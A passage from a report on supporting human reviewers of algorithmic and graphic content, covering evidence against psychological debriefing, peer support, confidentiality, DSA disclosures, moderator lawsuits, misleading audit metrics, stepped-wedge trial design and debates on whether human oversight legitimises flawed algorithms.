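None of these results favours debriefing. In one trial, the odds of having PTSD at one year were 2.5 times as high among debriefed people (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). This appears to be the trial reported by Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*. After 13 months, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* argues that this may be because going over the event again interferes with natural recovery.

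The evidence of harm is weaker than these figures suggest. By chance, the debriefed patients had worse burns and more symptoms at the start, both of which made a poor outcome more likely. Stileman and Jones (2023), in *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, report that the difference in outcomes disappeared once researchers adjusted for severity. They also note that the two trials with harmful results used debriefing with individual victims, sometimes for under an hour and with poorly trained leaders, whereas Mitchell had designed his method for teams of workers.

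Stileman and Jones therefore combined studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work. Studies that only compared people before and after debriefing found an improvement of 1.78 standard deviations. In randomised trials, the improvement was 0.05, with a confidence interval from 0.20 better to 0.10 worse. Much of the improvement in the before-and-after studies was therefore probably natural recovery. Across all the studies with a control group, the improvement was 0.11 and still not statistically significant. Single-session debriefing did slightly better, with a significant improvement of 0.19, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons and included weaker studies.

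Holding the debriefing session sooner may not solve the problem. The Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's *Does brief psychological debriefing help manage psychological distress after trauma* (2006) describes a trial of 77 people in which those who had a session within ten hours did better than those who waited more than 48 hours. Both groups had sessions, so the trial can't show whether either did better than people who had none.

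Group debriefing of colleagues may deserve more research, but these results can't justify forcing anyone to attend. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims "should cease". NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, tells services to "not offer psychologically-focused debriefing for the prevention or treatment of PTSD" (current guideline, 2018, quoted by Stileman and Jones), and this applies to voluntary sessions too. Colleagues can still talk about a case if they want to, and a supervisor can ask what went wrong with the software.

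### After a distressing case

An employer can instead give practical help at once, watch for symptoms that persist, and bring in a clinician when they do.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Shift leader or nearby colleague | Takes the reviewer off the queue, hands over urgent cases, asks what she needs and helps her get home |
| First three days | Trained colleague | Checks in briefly and privately, explains common reactions, arranges lighter duties and gives her the clinician's number |
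| Rest of the first month | Trained colleague, then a clinician if needed | Asks whether sleep, mood and unwanted images are improving, and refers her if they are not |
| After a month | Clinician | Assesses lasting symptoms, offers treatment and advises on duties |

A reviewer who talks of suicide, can't look after herself or has started drinking heavily to cope needs a clinician or the emergency services the same day, rather than after a month's wait.

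The help in the first hour resembles psychological first aid, which consists of information, comfort and practical support. Unlike debriefing, it generally doesn't involve asking people to recount what happened. Stileman and Jones note a lack of evidence that it works. It is still a decent way to treat someone who is upset and carries little obvious risk.

NICE's guideline suggests active monitoring for people with milder symptoms in the first month, which means contacting them again within that month and treating them only if they need it. For adults with PTSD or other clinically important symptoms, the guideline recommends individual trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, typically over 8 to 12 sessions. Eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which the patient recalls the event while following a moving object or similar stimulus, is another option for some.

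Trauma-focused therapy and debriefing both make people return to the memory. But debriefing is a single session for everyone, whereas a therapist first establishes that the patient is ill and agrees the treatment with her. They then have weeks to work on the memory and what it means to her, and the therapist can slow down if she gets worse.

The timetable is designed for a single distressing event. A moderator who sees a killing may see another the next morning, so she may never get past the timetable's first month. Her employer should offer regular confidential check-ups, perhaps every three months, as well as help after particular cases. A benefits reviewer who blames herself for a family's eviction may want to know whether her decision was reasonable, which a clinician can't tell her. Someone who understands the work should go through the file with her when she is ready, separately from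 any disciplinary inquiry.

### One moderator's four weeks

Suppose a moderator who works nights for a contractor opens a video of a man beating a small boy. She removes it and sends it to the person who deals with the police.

On the first night, her shift leader sees the report and takes her off the queue. He doesn't ask her to describe the clip. He finds her a quiet room, asks whether she would like company, and pays for a taxi when she decides to go home. She gets paid for the full shift.

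**The first week.** A trained colleague phones the moderator on Wednesday afternoon, before her next shift. She has slept for three hours and keeps seeing the boy's face. They agree that she will check spam for a week at her usual pay. On Friday she says that she should have noticed an earlier video from the same account. The colleague doesn't know whether that is true and doesn't pretend to. He asks an experienced moderator from another team to look into it.

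In the second week, she sleeps better but has cancelled a visit to her sister, who has a little boy. The colleague suggests seeing the clinician, and she says no. He accepts this and asks whether he may call again in a few days. The experienced moderator reports that the earlier video had come up in another queue, so she could not have seen it. She is relieved, although the images continue.

In the third week, she tries her old queue with the sound off and no clips of children. After two hours she goes back to spam. The next day she herself books a video appointment for five in the afternoon, when she is normally awake. The employer counts the appointment as working time.

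In the fourth week, the clinician finds that the reviewer has unwanted mental images on most days and avoids children. It is too early to diagnose PTSD, but her symptoms are serious enough to treat, and they agree to start trauma-focused therapy. With the reviewer's permission, the clinician tells the employer only that she can work but should not review material involving children for the next ten weeks.

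Another moderator might see the same clip, take the night off and be fine by Friday. The colleague should check on him too, but has no reason to keep asking once he says he has recovered.

### Support from trained colleagues

Trauma Risk Management (TRiM), which the UK military uses, gives a formal role to colleagues who, like the one in this example, are not therapists. They provide information, assess who is at risk of a lasting reaction and direct people to further help if their distress doesn't pass.

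The evidence for TRiM is better than for many peer programmes because it includes a randomised trial. Neil Greenberg and colleagues assigned 12 Royal Navy warships either to introduce TRiM or to carry on as before. They reported in 2010 that it did no harm and may have helped the ships function, but did not significantly improve the crews' psychological health. Twelve ships are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The findings also may not apply to moderators, who may work at home and hardly know their colleagues, whereas sailors live and work together for months.

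Some hospitals run similar programmes for staff after a patient has come to harm. At the University of Missouri, for example, a colleague on the ward helps first, then a trained peer, then a professional. Evaluations have relied largely on staff surveys and records of use, which can show that people like and use a programme, but not that it prevents illness. Stileman and Jones describe a review of early help for staff in high-risk jobs. It included 12 studies in which symptoms did not change, although participants in half of them found the help useful.

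*When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a survey that provides the best evidence on whether talking to colleagues helps moderators. Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those with access to mental health services, but distress did not differ significantly between those who used the services and those who didn't. This doesn't show that counselling fails, because people who seek it are probably more distressed to begin with. Similarly, less distressed people may find it easier to talk to colleagues.

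Peer support can also harm the people who give it. For *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, Sim and Choo (2026) interviewed 20 trained peer supporters in Singapore. Many had to decide for themselves when to refer someone to a professional, and some became exhausted. One had received little guidance beyond "do your self-care". Those in better-organised programmes had clear rules and supervision, and one used colour-coded check-ins to step back without embarrassment.

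An employer could easily create the same problem, although these were not workplace reviewers. A moderator who is good at listening may hear about all her colleagues' worst clips as well as viewing her own. She needs paid time for the role, a limit on how many people she supports, a clinician she can call, and the right to stop. *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* adds that moderators do better when they have some autonomy, feel competent and feel connected to others. It draws on nine papers, 18 interviews and five training manuals, so it explains how support might help but does not measure how much.

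### Measures tested on reviewers and measures borrowed from others

Only some of these measures have evidence from people who do review work.

| Measure | People studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale and blurring | Google moderators; online workers in simulations | Mixed effects on mood; strong fixed blurring reduces accuracy |
| Pleasant images in breaks | Experienced moderators | Little apparent benefit |
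| Talking to colleagues | Moderators, in a survey | Linked to lower distress, cause unclear |
| Psychological debriefing | Accident and burn victims, soldiers, emergency workers and others | No reliable prevention of PTSD, possible harm |
| TRiM | Royal Navy crews | No significant effect on psychological health |
| Hospital peer programmes | Clinicians | Mainly evidence of use and satisfaction |
| Trauma-focused therapy | Patients with PTSD from many causes | NICE recommends it |

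Trauma-focused therapy is probably the safest practice to borrow from other occupations, because clinicians choose it based on a patient's symptoms rather than their job. Programmes that rely on close teams are harder to transfer. The argument for daily limits, skipping and cool-down periods rests mostly on surveys and common sense, but these measures reduce exposure directly, and an employer can change or withdraw them if they don't help.

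### Confidentiality and access

A reviewer who thinks her manager will hear what she tells the counsellor will say little or stay away. The counsellor should therefore not report to anyone who sets the reviewer's quota, writes her appraisal or renews her contract. An outside provider may still lack independence because it wants to please the company that pays it. The contract should list what the employer receives: the number of sessions for billing, and any change of duties that the reviewer has agreed to disclose. The employer should not receive diagnoses, notes or individual questionnaire scores. Even totals can identify people in a team of six, so the provider should report only on larger groups.

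At the first meeting, the clinician should explain the exceptions to confidentiality, such as a serious risk to someone's life. The clinician should also tell reviewers about having experience with disturbing material and support of their own, which may reassure reviewers who fear traumatising the clinician. Any secrecy agreement should state that reviewers may describe their work to the clinician.

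A counselling service can be hard to use if it has too few counsellors. Das and colleagues cite a 2019 report that five counsellors supported about 450 Facebook moderators in Austin, Texas. If each counsellor held 25 sessions a week, a moderator could have one about every three and a half weeks, which is too seldom for weekly treatment. The employer would need an agreement with outside therapists to treat moderators who fall ill.

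Contract reviewers may have less access to psychological care. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a moderator who lacked the necessary health insurance and had to ask full-time colleagues to help pay for a psychiatric appointment. A platform can prevent this by requiring the same care for everyone who reviews its content, and by paying for that care separately so that the contracting firm can't save money by discouraging appointments.

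Night workers need someone they can reach during their shift, not a voicemail service that is checked in the morning. They also need appointments in paid time, at hours when they are awake.

Care should continue after moderators leave the job, because symptoms may emerge or persist then. A moderator who is halfway through therapy should be able to finish it with the same therapist. The employer could guarantee access for two years and have the provider, not a manager, contact former moderators three and twelve months after they leave. If 100 moderators leave in a year and ten of them need 12 sessions each, the total is 120 sessions, or about five weeks of one therapist's time.

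## Checking whether the support exists and works

A contract may promise former moderators two years of therapy, but outsiders will find it hard to learn whether any of them got an appointment. Auditors, regulators and works councils usually start with the organisation's published information. They can compare it with reviewers' on-the-record accounts and court records, then collect data on whether the support works.

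### What platforms must disclose

Article 42(2)(b) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report their moderators' qualifications and language skills, and the training and support they provide. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, these reports must appear at least every six months, and platforms published the first ones in a standard format in February 2026. The Commission's overview mentions qualifications and language skills but not support, so someone who relied on it might not know that the reports must cover support.

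Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025 and deals with support in one paragraph. Meta says its contracts with outside vendors mandate good pay, working conditions and psychological support. It says help can include individual and group sessions, and that an independent programme with clinical services runs around the clock. Meta gives no figures for how many moderators used this support, how long they waited or whether they got better. An auditor would need other evidence to test each claim.

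| Meta's claim | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Vendor contracts mandate psychological support | The clause itself, what Meta pays for care, and any action it took over a breach |
| Reviewers can have individual and group sessions | Sessions offered and held each month, by site, shift and type of contract |
| An independent programme runs day and night | Test calls at 3 a.m. in several languages, and the time until a clinician rings back |
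| Support depends on the type of content | A list of queues, with the hours and items of graphic material in each |
| Meta audits random samples of reviewers' decisions | Both kinds of error, by site, shift and type of contract |

Meta probably already holds much of the evidence for the last row. It published the share of automated removals on Facebook that it later reversed, broken down by language, which ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. An auditor could ask for the same figures for reviewers' decisions.

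Staff numbers can reveal gaps in support that the description leaves out. For Facebook and Instagram together, Meta lists 635 reviewers for German, three each for Estonian and Latvian, and one for Maltese. Three people working 40 hours each can cover at most 120 of the 168 hours in a week, and only if their shifts never overlap. An Estonian-language reviewer will therefore often have no colleague on shift who can read a post she is unsure about. She may be able to ask for help in English, but a translation can lose the insult or joke that the decision depends on.

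TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in its report on the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to the trade blog article *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Shopifreaks, 2026). This 41% fall is a good reason to ask about workload, but it doesn't show that each moderator has more to do, because software may have taken over some cases. If software took the easy cases, the remaining moderators could have fewer cases but harder work.

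Denmark's government centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati reviewed the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026). It found that the reports give limited insight and that the platforms give EU languages unequal priority. Auditors should note which version of a report they have used. Snap, for example, published its report on the second half of 2025 in February 2026 and replaced it in April with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

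Very large platforms must also have an independent audit every year and publish the result. KPMG (2026) compared these audits and found that outcomes were improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. A moderator who knows that a published description is false can report it anonymously through the European Commission's whistleblower tool. Other documents may be available on request outside the EU. For example, Meta says that its transparency report for Türkiye also covers moderators' training and support.

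### Settlements, lawsuits and union demands

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a class action that a former moderator started in California in 2018. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators who had worked for contractors in four American states. Each was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. The settlement averaged about $4,600 per person before lawyers' fees.

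Facebook also agreed to give moderators who regularly saw graphic material access to weekly individual sessions with a licensed professional and to monthly group sessions. Anyone in a crisis would get access to a counsellor within 24 hours. Contractors would have to screen applicants for resilience, post information about support at each workstation and tell moderators how to report a contractor that broke Facebook's standards. New tools would mute sound and show videos in black and white by default.

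An outsider can check terms like these. If each counsellor held 25 sessions a week, the Austin site would have needed 18 counsellors to see every moderator weekly. It had five, according to a 2019 report. The terms are less convincing as a programme of care. The evidence for greyscale is mixed, and screening applicants for resilience can shift the burden from the job to the worker. The main terms also covered counselling and screen controls but largely did not address the pace of the work.

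YouTube agreed in 2022 to settle with its moderators for about 4.3 million dollars. In January 2024, a labour court in Barcelona treated a moderator's mental illness as a work accident instead of an ordinary illness. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. Dr Kanyanya later made his diagnoses for that litigation. A settlement can create enforceable duties, but it usually ends the case before a judge has tested the evidence, so it can't show whether the earlier support was inadequate.

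Moderators' unions formed a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025, under the federation UNI Global Union, and published their own protocols that June. The protocols call for limits on daily exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas, living wages, and mental health care that continues for at least two years after a contract ends. Unlike the Facebook settlement, they would change the work that makes people ill as well as the treatment people get afterwards. The protocols don't bind employers that haven't agreed to them, but a works council could use them as a draft for its own agreement and add numbers where they set only an aim.

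### What AI developers say about their own reviewers

Article 42 does not require an AI developer to report on the people who label its data or test its models, unless the developer also runs a very large platform or search engine. Most public information about these workers' care has therefore come from journalists and the companies' own research papers.

In January 2023 *TIME* reported on the Sama workers who labelled descriptions of abuse for OpenAI. Four of them said that counselling sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, let workers refuse material without penalty and limited their exposure. All three accounts could be sincere, because a service can exist, and the client can believe that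 people use it, even though work pressure may keep workers from attending.

In a 2022 paper on red-teaming, Anthropic described the warnings it gave crowdworkers and a survey of how the work made them feel. Such a survey is useful, but workers who want more work from a client may hesitate to say that the last task upset them.

An auditor should ask an AI developer for the same evidence as it would ask of a platform. The request should cover subcontractors, because a worker three companies away from the developer may not appear in the developer's records.

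### How each measure can mislead

An organisation should know how long reviewers wait for advice, which of them use the support, how well they decide, how they feel and how many leave. In its checklist, the EDPS asks organisations to measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions and to report the figures to management regularly. Any of these measures can look good even when the support is not working.

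Average waiting times usually count only answered questions. Suppose reviewers ask 100 questions. Advisers answer 80 after an average of three minutes, and the reviewers who asked the other 20 give up after half an hour. The recorded average is three minutes, but the average for all 100 questions is at least 8.4. An average over the whole day can also hide a bad shift. If 1,100 daytime questions wait two minutes and 100 night-time questions wait 40, the overall average is about five minutes. The most useful figure is the share of questions answered while the reviewer could still change the decision, although it misses reviewers who have stopped asking.

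Low use of counselling may mean that few people need it or that few trust it. Suppose two sites have 100 moderators each, and eight at each site saw a counsellor last year. At the first site, ten moderators had severe symptoms, and the eight were among them. At the second, 40 had severe symptoms. Both sites report 8% use, but the first reached 80% of those in need and the second at most 20%. An employer can distinguish the two situations with a single anonymous questionnaire that covers symptoms, use of counselling and reasons for not using it. High use isn't always a good sign, since attendance may be compulsory or the material may have become more distressing.

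Organisations should also break down use of the support by shift and contract type. If 12% of employees and 2% of contractors see a counsellor, a difference in need is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The catch rate can rise because reviewers have learned to recognise the test files, because this month's files were easier, or because reviewers have started to reject more decisions, including correct ones. An auditor therefore also needs the wrongful override rate and should see how the organisation chose its tests.

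Symptom survey results can improve when ill people leave. Suppose a team of 100 has an average distress score of 12. If ten members who score 25 resign and their replacements score 8, the average falls to 10.3, although nobody has recovered. The provider can avoid this problem by having respondents create a private code that links their answers from one survey to the next, and by including people who have left. The code should not use a birthday or anything else that a manager could look up.

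Turnover is also hard to interpret. People leave because they are distressed, a better employer has opened nearby or their contract has ended. Low turnover can be a bad sign where migrants' work permits depend on the job, since distressed workers may feel unable to leave. An employer should separate resignations, dismissals and expired contracts, and count requests to move to another queue.

Almost any arrangement would look acceptable if the auditor chose the measures and thresholds after seeing the results. Langer and colleagues warn that audits can turn into after-the-fact justifications that present any form of oversight as the best one possible. They suggest adding an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear answer. The auditor should write down in advance what would count as failure, and speak to former reviewers found by a union as well as current ones chosen by the employer.

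### A staggered trial

Comparing figures before and after new support can't show that the support made the difference, because the software, the cases and the staff also change. A trial with a comparison group can. To find out how many test errors each group needs, let *p*₁ be the catch rate without the new support, *p*₂ the rate with it and *p̄* their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level,

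*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

A rise from 60% to 70% takes about 356 test errors in each group. This assumes that every answer is independent, and answers from the same team are not. Colleagues share habits, a supervisor and perhaps an adviser. If each team gives *m* answers and the correlation within a team is *ρ*, the organisation must multiply *n* by

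1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If each team gives 40 answers and the correlation between answers from the same team is 0.05, each group in the trial needs about 1,050 answers from 27 teams. At that correlation, a trial with fewer than 18 teams per group can't reach 80% power, however many test files each team reviews.

In a staggered (stepped-wedge) trial, every team starts without the new support and gets it later, in random order. This design needs fewer teams because each team is also compared with itself before and after it gets the support. The table shows a trial with 24 teams in four waves of six.

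| Wave | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Usual | New | New | New | New |
| Second | Usual | Usual | New | New | New |
| Third | Usual | Usual | Usual | New | New |
| Fourth | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | New |

Under the standard formula for these trials, with the same correlation, 17 test errors per team each month would be enough. That is fewer than two per reviewer in a team of ten, and 2,040 answers in total. The formula assumes that the support works immediately, that its effect stays constant and that differences between teams are stable. If a team's performance drifts from month to month, the trial needs more data.

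The organisation would run it in this order:

1. It guarantees the minimum support to everyone. The trial staggers only additions, such as a dedicated adviser, and nobody waits for urgent care.
2. It publishes the main measure, the planned analysis and the smallest gain that would justify the cost.
3. Somebody draws the order of the teams by lot, with a union or works council representative present. Whole teams change together, because a reviewer who has an adviser will pass on what she learns to the colleague beside her.
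4. An outsider prepares test files of similar difficulty for every month and assigns them at random.
5. The organisation records whether reviewers used the new help. If they never rang the adviser, a poor result doesn't show that advice is useless.
6. It publishes the result with its confidence interval, even if the support made no difference.

If the new support includes both an adviser and a lower quota, a better catch rate won't show which helped. An organisation with enough teams could give some of them only the lower quota. Psychological care also needs a slower timetable than advice, since a month is too short to tell whether people are recovering. Steps of three or four months would suit it better.

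Wrongful overrides are harder to measure. If 5% of outputs are wrong, raising the catch rate by ten points corrects five more errors in every 1,000 outputs. A rise of about half a percentage point in the wrongful override rate would cancel that gain. To detect a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the trial needs about 31,000 correct outputs in each group, before any allowance for teams. Experts could recheck only the overrides, about 5,400 across both groups, because a wrongful override can occur only where a reviewer changed something. At seven minutes each, this would take about 630 hours.

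A benefits office with 44 reviewers has perhaps four teams, too few to run such a trial alone. It could join with other offices that use the same software. Otherwise, it can start the support at different times for different teams and treat the results as a rough guide.

### Does support lend credibility to a bad system?

Even a successful trial doesn't show whether the software should be used at all. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. He argues that they rely on people for oversight that most research suggests people can't provide reliably, and that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms look safe.

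In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Better training might have prevented that arrest, but it would not have addressed why the city was using the system.

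Green accepts that research may improve oversight, for example through cognitive forcing, but doubts that it can remove the problem. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. They want both the algorithm's consistency and human flexibility, without saying which should take priority. Even perfect oversight would correct only errors, and if a system is unjust when it is accurate, correcting its errors makes it easier to defend.

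A ministry that can point to a night-time helpline for its reviewers, a panel of advisers and a good record of catching errors will find it easier to keep an algorithm it should have dropped.

Gaube and colleagues share the worry about symbolic oversight but think organisations can make oversight effective if certain conditions are met. Reviewers must have the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that works in the situation. Support can help with several of these conditions. A colleague may notice a missing fact, feedback improves interpretation, and a supervisor who doesn't punish overrides makes reviewers more willing to act. But colleagues can't supply data that the software doesn't show, or undo a decision that has already taken effect.

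Gaube and colleagues turned the conditions into a template for auditors and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. They tested whether people could use the template, not whether oversight caught more errors afterwards. Their work is therefore a better answer to Green's claim that good oversight lacks a definition than to his claim that it rarely works.

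A simple calculation shows how demanding the task can be. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *w* the wrongful override rate. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the catch rate is higher than

*w* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Needed if *w* is 1% | Needed if *w* is 3% | Needed if *w* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 27% | 45% |
| 5% | 19% | 57% | 95% |
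| 2% | 49% | Impossible | Impossible |

Better software is harder for a reviewer to improve on, as Green's argument implies. But the table counts all mistakes equally. If wrongly stopping a family's income does ten times as much harm as wrongly continuing a payment, the catch rate needed in the benefits office falls to a tenth of these figures, and review is worthwhile in every row. People may also have a right to a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as having somebody listen to circumstances that no data field covers.

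Green and his critics therefore disagree less than they first appear to. The evidence Green wants from agencies would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will use the algorithm, and from monitoring afterwards. The experiments could test the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set out. Green is right that the burden of proof should lie with the organisation that wants to use the system, because the people the system might harm seldom have access to the evidence.

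### When to redesign the job or withdraw the system

More support is the right response when reviewers lack help that they could use and that would change their decisions or protect their health. Sometimes reviewers already use such help and the results are still poor.

Sometimes support can't fix the problem, and the job needs redesigning. If reviewers keep asking colleagues for the same missing fact, the screen should show it. If advisers answer within two minutes but decisions take effect within one, the organisation has to delay the decisions. If moderators attend therapy and still get worse as long as they stay on the same queue, they need less exposure, and a larger counselling budget would mostly pay for treating harm that the employer keeps causing. A trial can also show that the job needs redesigning. If a team has used its adviser and the catch rate hasn't risen, the organisation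 should check which errors the team still misses and whether anyone could have seen them from the file.

The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until its owner has dealt with the risks. This seems to conflict with Wagner's criterion that reviewers should regularly use their power to disagree, but an auditor can apply both by looking at the reasons for the overrides. Reviewers are there to make scattered overrides for personal circumstances, but if they override four hundred decisions because of the same blank address field, the system has a fault that the developer should have repaired after the first few.

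An organisation should withdraw the system, at least until it has solved the problem, in any of these cases:

- Well-supported reviewers who use the system make more harmful mistakes than similar reviewers working without it.
- The same serious fault returns after staff have reported it, and nobody with the power to repair it will do so.
- The system does grave harm before anyone can intervene, and the organisation can't delay or limit what it does.
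- Nobody can find out which outputs were wrong, so no one can show that review protects anybody.
- The use is unlawful or unjust even when the output is accurate.

The first case requires comparing reviewers who have the software with people who don't. Organisations often skip this and compare reviewers only with the software itself. The benefits office could make this comparison by removing the fraud mark from a random sample of files for a few months and having an expert decide those files again later. Green would leave a decision to people alone where it needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

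A manager who bought the software, or who has promised savings from it, should not be the only person who can decide to stop using it. The organisation can name somebody else before launch, when it also sets the thresholds and the date of the first review. It also needs a plan for the remaining cases. If the benefits office switches off its fraud marks on a Friday, claimants still need their payments on Monday, and the reviewers will need another way to choose which files to check.
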